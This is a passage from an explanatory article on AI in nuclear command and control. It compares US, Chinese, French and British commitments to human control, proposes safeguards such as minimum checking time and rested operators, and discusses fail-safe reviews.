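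The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not rely on it for a credible response. A president can therefore wait, but crews must still practise for a launch within half an hour, and a president who wants to keep the option of launching under attack still faces that deadline.

Dropping the option would help people who were tired or had just woken up. In half an hour, much of a person's sleep inertia can clear, an adviser can join the call and officers can compare more data. Waiting would let people check a warning for longer without losing the chance to respond, though it wouldn't remove the stress of a real war or guarantee better judgement.

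### What promises of human control require

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan describes the agreement as non-binding. A president could approve an AI's recommendation after a few seconds and still comply with the agreement.

France, Britain and the United States made a broader commitment in a working paper they submitted to the United Nations in 2022. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover the warning crew as well as the president, but the three countries didn't mention AI or specify how much checking counts as involvement. According to Shanahan, an early draft of a US-led declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version had no reference to nuclear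 weapons.

US law also focuses on human action. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A missile crew that authenticated an order would satisfy this principle even if the order was based on a false warning.

| Commitment | Human decision or action | Minimum time | Independent data | Rested operator |
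|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi agreement | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| French, British and US working paper | Required, including for information behind the decision | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| US defence authorisation act | Required when carrying out an order | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The American practice of using two physically different kinds of sensor comes closer to requiring independent data, but it doesn't ensure that readings from both have arrived before the president hears a recommendation.

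Diplomats had apparently not filled these gaps by late 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, expired early that year. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that countries still needed to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Amoroso and colleagues propose a treaty covering system design, responsibility within the command structure and training against automation bias. They want governments to put these measures into military doctrine and manuals if countries can't agree on a treaty.

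A treaty would be hard to verify because governments are unlikely to let rivals watch their warning crews or inspect their software. But a government could adopt stricter rules for its own forces without a treaty. It could guarantee crews a minimum time for checking, require each recommendation to list the sensors that had not yet reported, and let a tired officer hand over a shift without penalty.

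Fail-safe reviews could test whether such rules work. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. She calls on every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take AI into account, and questions what human control means if AI speeds up decisions so much that people must rely on it to keep up.

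Congress required a new independent review of US nuclear safety in its defence act for fiscal year 2022, but the findings do not seem to be public. A review that examined only equipment and written procedures could miss most of the problems in this area. Reviewers would also need to watch crews handle realistic false alarms and real attacks in a simulator, by day and at the end of a night shift, with and without the software. They would need many crews, because even if 30 crews in a row rejected a false alarm, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent.
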